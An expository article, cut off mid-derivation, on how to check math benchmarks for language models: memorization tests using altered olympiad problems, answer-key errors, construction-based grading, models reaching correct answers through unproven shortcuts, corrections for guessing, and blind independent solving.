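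Some of the changes go deeper. An Austrian problem from 2017 asks for the largest possible x + y + z when x, y and z are positive and 16xyz = (x + y)²(x + z)². The altered version introduces a triangle with sides a, b and c through the substitution x = a + b − c, y = b + c − a, z = c + a − b. The sum x + y + z turns into a + b + c, and the condition turns into

a²b² = (a + b − c)(b + c − a)(c + a − b).

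The altered problem has an extra factor of 2 on the right-hand side, which raises the maximum from 4 to 8. A model that gives the memorized answer to the Austrian problem will therefore be wrong.

Another example shows how much care this takes. A Czech-Slovak problem asks for which nonzero integers k an odd number of integer pairs (x, y) satisfy

k = (x² − xy + 2y²)/(x + y).

The altered version clears the fraction and changes variables. It asks for which even integers d an even number of pairs satisfy (x + 2y − d)² = xy. The switch from "odd" to "even" is necessary for the answer key to be correct. The original excludes x = y = 0 because it would mean dividing by zero, but clearing the fraction allows that pair. This adds one pair in every case, so odd counts become even. The answer changes from the nonzero multiples of 7 to the nonzero multiples of 14.

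Luong and colleagues tested five models on both versions, with eight answers to each problem:

| Model (2025) | Original problems | Altered problems | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75.0% | 73.1% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.7% | 68.2% | 3.5 |
| o4-mini | 71.4% | 67.9% | 3.5 |
| o3 | 63.9% | 61.1% | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.8% | 23.0% | 1.8 |

Much stronger models have since replaced all five. The drops are small, and the order of the models stays the same. Each score is based on 3,200 answers. If the answers are independent, two scores can differ by about two points by chance, so the smallest drops are borderline, although all five scores fell. Luong and colleagues write that the gap reaches 11.2 points for o4-mini, but the largest gap they list for that model is 6.3 points, in combinatorics. In number theory, three of the five models did slightly better on the altered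 problems.

The drop reflects added difficulty as well as memorization. Irrelevant details can mislead a solver who has never seen the original, and a substitution adds a step because the solver must undo it. Two or three points is therefore closer to an upper limit on what these models gained from recalling specific answers. It is a weaker guide to what they gained from remembering methods, which usually still work on the altered problems.

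### RIMO and the table of rounded fractions

RIMO's 335 integer-answer problems come from IMO papers and shortlists from 1959 to 2023. Of these, 236 come from the shortlists, the booklets of candidate problems from which the IMO jury chooses. Chen and colleagues give two typical examples of how they rewrote problems to have integer answers. A proof that several circles pass through one point may become a question about how many points the circles share, and a search for all triples of integers may become a request for a + b + c. Such changes let them keep 95 geometry problems, almost as many as the 96 in algebra. They say the changes preserve each problem's logical core and difficulty.

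The scores cast doubt on that. In 2025 the August 2024 version of GPT-4o answered 33% of RIMO's problems correctly, although Vals AI had measured only 14% for the same version on AIME, a much easier contest. Part of the reason may be that the problems are familiar to the models, since IMO questions are widely available online. The answers also contribute. The answer is 0 or 1 in 96 of the 335 items, and about two thirds of those 96 are really true-or-false claims. Every model did better on these 96 items than on the rest. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored 67% on them and 37% overall, so about 64 of its 123 correct answers came from them.

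Chen and colleagues print an example from the 2021 shortlist that shows what can go wrong. An n by n table has ⌊ij/(n + 1)⌋ in row i and column j, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to an integer. The original problem is to find all n ≥ 1 for which the entries add up to n²(n − 1)/4. The answer is every n for which n + 1 is prime.

The proof pairs each entry with another in the same column. Rows i and n + 1 − i of column j contain the rounded-down values of

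x = ij/(n + 1) and y = (n + 1 − i)j/(n + 1),

and x + y = j. If x is not an integer, rounding costs the pair exactly 1 and the two entries add up to j − 1. If x is an integer, so is y, and the entries add up to j. Let S be the sum of the whole table and K the number of cells in which n + 1 divides ij. Going through all the cells counts every entry twice, so

2S = n²(n − 1)/2 + K, and therefore S = n²(n − 1)/4 + K/2.

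The sum has the required value exactly when K = 0. If n + 1 is prime, it cannot divide a product of two smaller positive integers, so K = 0. If n + 1 is composite, say ab with a and b both between 2 and n, then the cell in row a and column b makes K positive.

An infinite set of values of n cannot go into an integer-only key. The rewritten problem therefore asks for the smallest n ≥ 1 that gives the required sum and is not prime, and the key lists 4. Small cases are quick to check:

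| n | Sum of the entries | n²(n − 1)/4 | Equal? | Is n prime? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 5 | 4.5 | no | yes |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | yes | no |

The right answer is 1. The table for n = 1 has the single entry ⌊1/2⌋ = 0, the formula also gives 0, and 1 is not prime. Whoever rewrote the problem presumably read "not prime" as "composite" and forgot that 1 is neither. The answer 4 would have been correct if the problem had said "composite" or asked for n ≥ 2.

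The original shortlist answer was right, so the rewriting created this error in the answer key. Comparing sources would not have caught it, because the shortlist, the forums and the videos all answer only the original question. Chen and colleagues write that each shortlist problem keeps the jury's official integer, but the jury never gave an integer for this one. Somebody has to solve every rewritten problem again from its final wording.

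The error lowers a perfect solver's score by 0.3 points out of 100 and gives credit to a solver who makes the same oversight as the writer. The loss of difficulty matters just as much. The original requires an argument that covers every n, while the rewritten version only requires filling in four small tables with 30 entries in all, which takes patience but no advanced mathematics.

### Asking for a construction instead

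Benchmark builders can avoid much of this by having the program check an object instead of a number. *MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) collects contest problems that ask the solver to build something, such as a matrix, a coloring or a set of integers. Such an object can be very hard to find, but checking it usually takes only a few lines of code.

One problem from a 2012 university contest is to find the smallest possible rank of an n by n matrix with zeros on the diagonal and positive numbers everywhere else. (The rank is the number of independent rows.) For n ≥ 3 the answer is 3, which a final-answer benchmark would store and many solvers could guess. MathConstruct instead states that the rank is 3, sets n = 10, and asks for such a matrix. A program checks the dimensions, the diagonal, the signs of the other entries and the rank. One solution has (i − j)² in row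 i and column j. This equals i² − 2ij + j², so the matrix is a sum of three matrices of rank 1 and has rank at most 3. The program accepts any valid matrix, so the problem doesn't need an answer key, which could be wrong.

Each problem also comes in several sizes. In this example, the program draws n at random between 6 and 15. The 126 problems give 475 versions in total, and Balunović and colleagues report two scores. Average accuracy credits each version separately, while robust accuracy counts a problem only if the model solves every version. In early 2025 the best model was o3-mini, since surpassed by stronger models, with 54% average accuracy and 35% robust accuracy. A person who knows that (i − j)² works can write down the matrix for any n, but o3-mini often succeeded with one value and failed with another, which a test with only one version of each problem would miss.

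A problem can become trivial if its size is too small, as the matrix problem does at n = 2, because no 2 by 2 matrix has a rank above 2. Very large sizes mainly test whether a model can write thousands of numbers without a mistake. The builders therefore flagged every problem whose solution ran to more than 4,000 characters, and they had a coding agent look for problems that could be solved by brute force. They also wrote a general solution for each problem and ran it through the checking program, a test that rewritten final-answer problems rarely get. Passing this test proves that the requested object exists.

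Different kinds of contest problems fit this format with small changes. The benchmark can replace a proof that infinitely many objects exist with the task of finding a certain number of them. For a problem about finding a maximum, it can give the maximum and require an object that attains it. A 2022 IMO problem involves filling an n by n board with the numbers 1 to n² to minimize the number of "uphill" paths. The olympiad collection Omni-MATH stores the minimum, 2n(n − 1) + 1. MathConstruct sets n = 4, gives the minimum as 25, and requires a board that attains it.

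The main drawback is that few problems are suitable. The team read about 3,500 problems from 20 competitions, selected 158, and discarded 32 of those in review. They kept less than 4%, including only four geometry problems, because hardly any olympiad geometry problems require a construction that a program can check. Errors are also still possible, since the checking program may have a bug. Balunović and colleagues tested their programs on correct solutions and, where possible, on wrong ones, but they concede that nobody can anticipate every wrong solution.

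For many problems, a construction is also only half of the solution. The matrix of squares shows that rank 3 is possible, but the contest also required a proof that rank 2 is impossible, which the program doesn't check. The same limit applies to the open-problems edition of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which uses this method for unsolved research questions. One problem is to find a polynomial with a certain property. A proposed polynomial is quick to check, but no known search can find one that works. Epoch AI acknowledges in *About FrontierMath* that a computer can often verify only one side of a statement, and that some of the problems probably have no solution. If the polynomial doesn't exist, a model that proves this has nothing to submit.

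## What a correct number shows about the reasoning behind it

A final-answer benchmark gives a lucky guess the same credit as a complete derivation. Many right answers come from shortcuts that happened to work.

### Shortcuts that reach the right number

Sun and colleagues found several shortcuts in the responses of o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025. One problem asks for the largest area of a triangle whose sides satisfy 2a² + b² + c² = 4. The model noticed that the condition treats b and c alike, assumed that b = c, and got the correct answer, √5/5. The assumption is true here, and a proof takes only a few lines. Let h be the height above side a, and let x be the distance from the foot of that height to the midpoint of the side. Then

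b² + c² = 2h² + 2x² + a²/2,

and the condition becomes 5a²/2 + 2h² + 2x² = 4. The area is ah/2, so any x other than 0 uses up part of the 4 without adding area. The best triangle has x = 0, which means b = c.

Assuming symmetry failed on a problem from the hard half of OlymMATH. The task is to minimize

(a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴)⁴ + 1000(a²b² + b²c² + c²a²)

for real numbers with a³b + b³c + c³a = 3. The model set all three equal to 1 and reported 81 + 3000 = 3081. But three unequal numbers also satisfy the condition with a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = 5 and a²b² + b²c² + c²a² = 2, and they give the true minimum, 625 + 2000 = 2625.

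Extrapolating from small cases is just as unreliable. In the AIME problem whose sums m + n begin 36, 432 and 62,208, o3-mini computed these first terms, guessed the formula 36·12^(2^(k−1) − 1), and derived the correct remainder, 248, without proving the formula. If x_k = m/n in lowest terms, the next term is (m² − mn + n²)/(3mn), and its numerator and denominator add up to (m + n)². The pattern continues only if a factor of exactly 3 cancels at every step, which is true but can't be proved from three terms.

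In Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO, a pattern from small cases leads to the wrong answer. The solver must find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 by 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. For grids of side 1, 2 and 3, the minimum is 0, 2 and 4, which suggests 2(n − 1), or 4048 tiles for the full grid. But a 4 by 4 grid needs only five tiles, not six, and the correct answer for the full grid is 2112, which is n + 2√n − 3 for n = 2025. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics, uses this problem as its opening example.

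A solver who finds an arrangement of 2112 tiles and assumes that fewer won't work gets the right number but skips the harder half of the solution. A solver may also prove a bound and assume that it can be attained. Part of the argument can likewise be missing when a problem asks for all solutions. On a functional equation from the 2016 IMO shortlist, o3-mini tried constant functions and then linear ones, found the two correct solutions, and stopped without showing that there are no others. The solution printed in Omni-MATH also omits this step.

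A model may also recall the answer to a similar problem, or find the answer by numerical search. For the first problem above, a search over many triangles returns 0.4472, which a solver may recognize as 1/√5. Since August 2026 the MathArena group has given models Python and a computer algebra system for its research questions, to match how people use models. These tools also make numerical search easier.

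### Correcting a score for guessing

Suppose a model truly solves a share k of the problems, and on the rest it reaches the right number with probability g, the guess rate. The observed score is

s = k + (1 − k)g, so k = (s − g)/(1 − g).

With g = 0.10 and an observed score of 0.60, k is 0.50/0.90, or about 0.56. Out of 100 problems, the model solves about 56 and guesses the answers to four or five of the other 44. The size of the correction depends on both the score and the guess rate:

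| Observed score | k if g = 0.001 | k if g = 0.10 | k if g = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

For AIME, g should be higher than 0.001, the chance that a random pick from the 1,000 possible answers is correct, because models don't guess at random. Contest answers are not spread evenly, and small numbers are especially common in some collections. In RIMO, 96 of the 335 answers are 0 or 1, so a program that always gave the more common of the two would score at least 14% without reading any problems. A model that has read the problem can do much better. Once o3-mini had the right pattern for the AIME sequence, it was almost certain to report 248, however many integers the format allowed.

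The guess rate therefore depends on how often shortcuts work on the problems that the model can't solve. Somebody has to read the solutions to estimate it, because the answer format alone is not enough. If a share v of the right answers come with a valid argument, then k = sv, and the first formula gives g = (s − sv)/(1 − sv).

### Grading the reasoning behind right answers

Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *Brains vs. Bytes*, had seven evaluators read models' solutions to 455 problems from the IMO shortlists of 2009 to 2023. The evaluators were former national olympiad medalists or had doctoral-level training in a relevant field. They marked each solution correct, partially correct or incorrect, and recorded the type of error. Where a problem had a definite final answer, they also recorded whether the model had found it. In this table, the guess rates in the last column follow from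 the formula above:

| Model (early 2025) | Right final answer | Fully correct solution, among right answers | Implied guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 63.2% | 0% | 63% |
| o3-mini | 48.3% | 14.3% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43.8% | 0% | 44% |
| o1-mini | 35.0% | 0% | 35% |
| o1 | 30.8% | 12.5% | 28% |

These rates are hundreds of times higher than one in a thousand, but they are rough. The percentages look like fractions of small samples (14 out of 29 is 48.3%, and 2 out of 14 is 14.3%), and the strict standard counts a nearly complete solution as a guess. Shortlist answers have been online for years, so models may have recalled some of them. A flawed write-up also does not prove that the model had no argument. In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that models often skip steps because they struggle to decide what to include.

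However, the types of error suggest that models take shortcuts. Models generalized from a few examples or used trial and error more often in solutions with a final answer than in pure proofs. In pure proofs, they more often invented facts or asserted steps without justification.

A later study, *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), used newer problems and stronger models. It took 112 final-answer problems from MathArena's 2025 contests, collected solutions that ended in the right number, and had people with olympiad experience check the arguments. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had scored about the same on answers alone, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini lost only 8% of its final-answer accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. Its final-answer accuracy must have been around 85% or slightly higher, so it still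 found the right number for about six in ten of the problems that it failed to prove. Some of those failed proofs were probably sound derivations with a gap.

All these models are now old. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the gap between right answers and right reasoning shrinks for the best and largest models. This is consistent with the 2026 IMO, where several systems wrote complete proofs for all six problems. Weaker models still fall short on the hardest problems. In the tests in *AutoFyn Technical Report*, none of the 18 runs by models below the top tier solved Problem 3.

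### Answer tests and proof tests compared

People often illustrate the gap with two tests from Google DeepMind. IMO-AnswerBench scores short answers. Its companion, IMO-ProofBench, has 60 problems that require full proofs, which human experts mark from 0 to 7. Thirty basic problems range up to the middle of IMO difficulty, and thirty advanced ones make up five complete IMO-style papers. Luong and colleagues tested these models in August and September 2025:

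| Model | IMO-AnswerBench | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think, IMO version | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| o4-mini | 67.9% | 37.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |

GPT-5 scored 65.6% on IMO-AnswerBench and 20.0% on the advanced proofs, but the two tests contain different problems, so the drop isn't a reliable measure of guessing. Eighteen of the advanced problems were new, and the advanced set is harder than IMO-AnswerBench. Gemini Deep Think even scored higher on the basic proofs than on the short answers. The models' ranking is better evidence. Grok 4 beat GPT-5 by 7.5 points on answers but trailed it by 12.3 points on basic proofs. Both models were given the same problems in each test, so a difference in overall difficulty can't easily explain the reversal.

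ComBench allows a closer comparison, because half of its 100 problems ask for both a proof and an explicit object, such as a coloring or a tiling. A judge model marks the proof, and a program checks the object. If the object fails the check, a high proof mark is lowered. The best model in June 2026, GPT-5.5, averaged 65.4% on the whole benchmark, or 75.3% counting only the best of its four attempts at each problem. Newer models have since overtaken it.

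On the problems that ask for an object, the smaller model Qwen3.6-35B earned 24.9% of the proof marks, while 40.5% of its objects passed the check. GPT-5.5's figures were much closer, at 72.3% and 75.0%. Finding a valid object without being able to justify it is much like finding the right number without a derivation, and the weaker model did it more often here. Gemma-4-31B, however, did slightly better on proofs than on objects. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the proofs that lost marks, 41% lacked the central idea and another 20% proved or optimized the wrong statement, both more serious failures than careless writing.

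The latest models still rank differently on answers than on proofs. GPT-6.1 Sol led Claude Opus 5.5 by 91.5% to 82.1% on MathArena's September 2026 questions from new research papers, but Opus led by 47.2% to 35.8% on that month's formal proofs in Lean. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that Opus may have an edge in Lean because it is better at coding, so the reversal doesn't necessarily mean that its mathematical reasoning is stronger.

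### The case for final answers

Proof grading is slow and expensive. For the Open Proof Corpus, 13 judges took four weeks to grade about 5,000 proofs. For the second round of First Proof, a test that uses problems from research mathematicians, the organizers paid experts to spend two days grading at Harvard. One organizer told Scientific American that grading is "kind of a painful, thankless task". By contrast, a program can compare two numbers at almost no cost and gives the same result every time.

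Experts also disagree about proofs. In the Open Proof Corpus, two judges reached the same verdict on 90.4% of the proofs they both read. If each judge errs independently with probability p, then (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, so each judge errs about 5% of the time. The First Proof graders accepted proofs with minor, easily fixed flaws, and some solutions were borderline under that standard. For comparison, MathArena's automated check of final answers matches the true label on 99.65% of responses.

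Using models to grade proofs lowers the cost, but their grades can still be disputed. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found that the wording of the grading instructions affected every model's accuracy, by as much as 27% for GPT-5.2. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), the model graders disagreed with a human on 121 of 1,000 proofs, partly over whether a solver may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Newer graders agree with people more often. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), a panel of IMO medalists agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol's pass-or-fail verdict on 48 of 50 proofs.

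If the answer key is correct, a wrong final answer also proves that the solution is wrong, however convincing it looks. Guessing matters less as scores rise. At 97%, even a guess rate of 0.40 adds only two points. It is a bigger problem on hard tests where models score 20% or 60%, and those are the tests that still separate the strongest models.

### Making answers hard to guess

The usual remedy is to ask for a large number with no obvious structure. FrontierMath requires that a solver who hasn't done the work have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer, according to Digital Applied (2026). A mathematician who wrote problems for its hardest tier recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that every answer had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits. With g = 0.01, an observed score of 0.60 corresponds to a k of 0.596, so correcting for guessing barely changes the score.

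The rule is hard to enforce. A second review of 35 FrontierMath problems found two that were too easy to guess, according to systems-analysis.ru. Making an answer long protects only against random guesses. The sum in the AIME sequence has an enormous number of digits by the 2025th term, yet the formula that o3-mini guessed from three terms gives every digit correctly. Luong and colleagues replaced n with 25 in the problem about 2n sets to make the pattern harder to guess, but a solver can put n back, work out the answers 1, 3 and 5 for the first three values of n, and continue the pattern to 49.

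A better safeguard is to choose problems where shortcuts give wrong numbers, as in the tiling problem and the problem with a minimum of 2625. Before release, builders can test each problem by setting all the variables equal, fitting a formula to the first few cases and running a numerical search. If any of these shortcuts gives the answer in the key, builders can change or drop the problem. The tests take minutes per problem and don't need an expert grader.

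Builders can also ask models to say when they are guessing. This would have achieved little in 2025, since models admitted that they couldn't solve the problem in only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the Open Proof Corpus, and o3 wrote all but five of those. By August 2026, GPT-6 Astra had labeled all 13 of its wrong answers to MathArena's research questions as guesses. If models label their right answers as honestly, builders can count the correct guesses directly. The labels may become less reliable once the score depends on them, because a developer could then raise the score by training the model to sound certain.

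## Solving each problem before reading the published solution

Independent solving gives the builder an answer that doesn't depend on the source. The solver receives only the problem statement, in the exact wording the models will see, and works until they have an answer or time runs out. They then write down the answer and an outline of the argument before opening the published solution. Without this record, the solver could easily read the solution and decide that it was what they had meant all along.

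*PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of theoretical physics problems, uses a strict version of this procedure. Its blind solver sees only the problem statement, and reviewers receive the attempt with any unfinished parts left in. They compare it with the reference solution and the grading criteria, because a disagreement can mean that the solver made a mistake, the wording is ambiguous or the reference is wrong. If the statement changes, a solver must also attempt the new version blind. To detect edits, the builders compute a hash of each blind attempt and review, a short code that changes if the file does, and check it against the final files.

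The person who picked the problem is a poor choice of solver, because filtering for numerical answers requires looking at the answer, and olympiad collections often print the solution close to the problem. It is safer to copy the problem statement onto a clean sheet and give it to somebody else.

### Why the solution stays closed

Reading a finished solution takes much less time than finding one, but readers skip steps and can miss errors in an answer key. In *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) studied how journals check proofs, using 95 interviews, 87 of them with journal editors, and about 100 technical referee reports. Referees rarely check a paper line by line. They study the few difficult steps in the argument and skip those they think they could do themselves. One referee said of a 34-page paper with an excellent first half, "I simply believed the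 second part because it was very plausible." Authors leave out details for much the same reason, so a mistake can survive in a step that neither the author nor the referee examined.

*EEFSUVA* (Khatibi, Radamovich and Brenner, 2025) includes a solution that reaches the right answer with a wrong number in its last step. The problem asks for the greatest integer n above 10 that leaves an odd remainder when divided by every square between 2 and n/2. The last step writes n as 338 + b, where b is the remainder on division by 169, limits b to at most 137, and gives 338 + 137 = 505. But 338 + 137 is 475. The largest odd remainder on division by 169 is 167, and 338 + 167 is 505. A reader who already knows the answer can easily miss the error because the line ends in the expected number. Someone who solves the problem first is more likely to catch it, having had to work out the 167.

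According to Greiffenhagen, mathematicians usually find errors in published papers when they try to use a result or prove it another way. Hardly anyone uses the answer to a contest problem for anything else, so the solver has to check it by proving it another way.

Experiments on reading proofs support the same conclusion, though less directly. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and those who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it. Weber (2008) describes an earlier study in which many of the 16 experienced high-school teachers accepted flawed arguments. In another, trainee elementary teachers judged arguments by their layout, accepting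 flawed ones in the two-column format familiar from school geometry and rejecting valid ones written as paragraphs.

In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, however, Weber and Czocher (2019) showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians, who disagreed about a visual proof and a computer-assisted one but largely agreed that the ordinary proofs were valid. This agreement about valid proofs is weaker evidence of how often readers notice that an ordinary-looking proof is wrong, which is what matters for an answer key. None of these studies had one group solve a problem and another read its solution, so the size of the advantage of solving first is unknown.

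### EEFSUVA

Khatibi and colleagues followed the blind procedure when they built EEFSUVA, a set of 39 problems mostly from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Their sources include the All-Soviet Union competitions of 1961 to 1992, the Balkan olympiad, the Tuymaada olympiad in Russia, the Zhautykov olympiad in Kazakhstan, and national contests in Bulgaria and Romania. Nearly all the problems are at least five years old. Most of these contests consist mainly of proofs, so each yielded at most two problems with numerical answers, and often only one. The olympiad part of the set must therefore draw on at least sixteen contests.

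The remaining problems come from two textbooks by the Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold and from his *Mathematical Trivium*, an exam of 100 problems for advanced students. Khatibi and colleagues count six Arnold problems in the text, but they report a success rate of 28.57% for that group, which is two out of seven.

For each problem, they worked out an answer and outlined a solution before consulting the source. They then compared their work with the published solution, which tested both. The *Trivium* has no official solutions, so the answer key for those problems is based only on their work.

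GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro were tested in 2025 on 39 problems. Each problem went into a new chat so that nothing carried over from the previous one. A problem counted as failed only if the model gave a wrong number in two separate chats, so the scores are pass@2. GPT-5 scored 35.89% (14 problems) and Gemini scored 0%. GPT-5 solved all the algebra problems, three sevenths of the number theory problems and a quarter of the combinatorics problems.

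Khatibi and colleagues compare these results with the MathArena group's scores for the 2025 IMO, where GPT-5 earned 38.10% of the marks and Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.55%. They conclude that their problems are about as hard as the IMO's for GPT-5 and harder for Gemini. But the IMO scores are for written proofs, while EEFSUVA grades only the final number. With 39 problems, GPT-5's EEFSUVA score also has a 95% interval of about ±15 percentage points, which is too wide to show a small difference in difficulty even if the two tests measured the same thing.

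Gemini's score of zero probably doesn't reflect its ability. In the same year, the model answered 72% of the original olympiad problems on which IMO-AnswerBench is based. Even if it had only a 10% chance of solving each EEFSUVA problem in two attempts, the probability of missing all 39 would be 0.9³⁹, or less than 2%. Errors in the answer key probably don't explain the score, because Gemini also failed the 14 problems where GPT-5 agreed with the key. Khatibi and colleagues may have kept only problems that Gemini had failed, which would guarantee a score of zero, as it did for the four models that the MathArena group used to select Apex. Khatibi and colleagues do not report whether they dropped any problems that a model had solved.

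They also leave out how many people solved each problem and how often the blind answer differed from the published one. A reader therefore can't tell whether the check found ten errors in the sources or none.

There seem to be no newer scores on EEFSUVA, but we can't infer much about current models from the 2025 results, because models have improved quickly even on harder final-answer questions. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 questions from research mathematics. In May 2026 the best model solved 44 in a single run. In September GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro each solved 91, this time with web search and code execution.

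### What agreement is worth

Suppose that two people solve a problem separately and that each is right with probability p. Both are right with probability p², and then they necessarily agree. Both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², and in that case they give the same wrong answer with some probability q. The probability that an agreed answer is wrong is therefore

(1 − p)²q / (p² + (1 − p)²q).

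With p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, this is 0.002/0.812, or about 0.25%. A single solver of the same ability is wrong 10% of the time, so the second solver cuts the error rate by a factor of about forty. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the result is 0.08/0.44, or about 18%, so agreement is weak evidence.

| Each solver is right with probability | q = 0.05 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.06% | 0.25% | 0.6% |
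| 0.8 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.2% | 8.2% | 18% |

At these rates, a set of 39 agreed answers like EEFSUVA's would have between almost no expected errors and seven. Knowing the number of disagreements would narrow the range, because the denominator of the formula is the share of problems on which the solvers agree, which is 81% in the first example and 44% in the second. If a builder reports that two solvers agreed on four problems out of five, readers can make a fair estimate of p.

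The value of q depends on the problem more than on the length of the answer. If wrong answers were random, two solvers would almost never hit on the same ten-digit number. But people who get a problem wrong often do so for the same reason. AMO-Bench's problem about the smallest sum of x₁, …, x₂₀₂₄, where x_k + x_m ≥ km whenever k < m, contains a good trap. The familiar inequality

(k² + m²)/2 ≥ km

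suggests the choice x_k = k²/2. It satisfies every condition, and the sum is 1,382,935,950, a whole number that looks like a proper contest answer. The true minimum is 506 lower, at 1,382,935,444. The two sides of the inequality are equal only if k = m, but the problem always compares two different numbers, so every condition holds with at least 1/2 to spare. Subtracting 1/4 from each x_k uses up that slack. Two good students who both think of the inequality and stop there will agree on all ten digits of a wrong answer.

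Short answers raise q as well. One EEFSUVA problem asks how many pairs of integers (m, n) make

√(n + √2016) + √(m − √2016)

a rational number. The answer is 1, and the pair is (50, 50). A solver who finds this pair by trial and gives up looking for others will also report 1. Had there been a second pair, two such solvers would have agreed on a wrong count.

A third solver helps less than one might expect when there is a trap. If a single wrong answer accounts for all the coincidences, each solver who goes wrong falls for it with probability √q. For p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the chance that a unanimous answer from three solvers is wrong is then

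0.4³ × 0.5^1.5 / (0.6³ + 0.4³ × 0.5^1.5),

or about 9.5%. That is still one answer in ten or eleven, and all three agree on only a quarter of the problems.

Using an average value of p makes agreement look more reliable than it is. Suppose half the problems in a set are easy, with p = 0.99, and half are hard, with p = 0.6. The average is 0.795, and with q = 0.5 the formula gives an error rate of 3.2% among agreed answers. The actual rate is 5.6%, because nearly all the errors come from the hard half.

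In practice, the published solution often takes the place of a second solver, and it is usually more reliable than the person checking it. Suppose 2% of published answers are wrong. If a reader notices 30% of these errors, 1.4% of the accepted answers are still wrong. A blind solver with p = 0.9 who, when both are wrong, gives the same answer as the source half the time flags 95% of the errors and leaves about 0.1%. However, the blind solver disagrees with the source on nearly 12% of the problems, and in five out of six of these cases the solver is wrong. Someone has to check all of these cases to find the few real errors.

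### Ways to confirm an answer

A solver who confirms the answer before opening the solution raises p, and a solver who looks for likely traps lowers q. For problems that ask for a largest or smallest value, the best confirmation is a pair of matching bounds: a proof that nothing can beat the answer and an example that attains it. In the AMO-Bench problem, pairing the neighbors gives the lower bound of 1,382,935,444, and x_k = k²/2 − 1/4 attains it. This choice satisfies every condition, since

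x_k + x_m − km = ((m − k)² − 1)/2,

which is never negative when k and m are different integers. A solver who had only the example x_k = k²/2 would notice at this point that the bound and the example were 506 apart.

EEFSUVA's graph problem works the same way. Nine points are joined by lines so that any five of the points have at least two lines among them, and the solver must find the smallest possible number of lines. For the lower bound, let a_n be the minimum for n points. Take a best arrangement of n + 1 points and remove each point in turn. Every line disappears twice, once with each of its ends, so it survives in n − 1 of the n + 1 smaller arrangements. Each smaller arrangement has at least a_n lines, and therefore

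(n − 1)a_{n+1} ≥ (n + 1)a_n.

Starting from a₅ = 2 and rounding up at each step gives at least 3, 5, 7 and 9 lines for six, seven, eight and nine points. Three separate triangles have nine lines in total, and any five of their corners have at least two lines between them, because the choice with the fewest lines takes two corners from each of two triangles and one from the third. The lower bound and the example therefore agree, and the minimum for nine points is 9. A solver who found only the triangles would have the right answer without having shown that fewer lines are impossible.

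Small cases are the quickest check. With only x₁ and x₂ in the AMO-Bench problem, the single condition is x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2, so the minimum is 2. The wrong formula, k²/2, gives 2.5, so this check rules it out in a few seconds. A numerical search on the full problem is much less useful because the right and wrong totals differ by about four parts in ten million, and a search that stops at an accuracy of one part in a million is too coarse to separate them.

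Khatibi and colleagues also print a problem for which Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 2025, gave an answer that the smallest case refutes. There are n boxes, and box i starts with i coins. In each step the player picks k + 1 boxes, removes at least half of the coins from k of them, and adds coins to the remaining one, as many as the number on its label. The game ends when a box is empty. The question is how many boxes are needed, as a formula in k and with a minimum of k + 1, for the game to go on forever. For k = 1 Gemini answered 3, but two boxes are enough:

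| Step | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 |
| Take 1 from box 2, add 1 to box 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Take 1 from box 1, add 2 to box 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Take 2 from box 2, add 1 to box 1 | 2 | 1 |

The last position has occurred before, so the player can repeat the same moves forever. *PHYRD* states in its rules for checking results that a numerical case can disprove a general claim but cannot prove it. A formula that holds for k = 1, 2 and 3 may still fail at k = 4, as the pattern for the IMO tiling problem does.

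An exhaustive search proves an answer if the solver first shows that only finitely many candidates exist. In the problem with the odd remainders, a program finds no solution above 505 however long it runs, but that alone doesn't rule out a larger n. The published solution contains an argument that n must be below 576. With that bound, the remaining candidates can be checked by hand. An even n fails because it leaves an even remainder on division by 4, and every odd number from 507 to 575 fails because it leaves an even remainder on division by 169.

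For the problem with √2016, a search only makes sense after some algebra. No list of decimals can show that a number is rational. Squaring the expression shows that m must equal n, that n² − 2016 must be a perfect square p², and that 2(n + p) must be a perfect square too. The first of these squares means that

(n − p)(n + p) = 2016,

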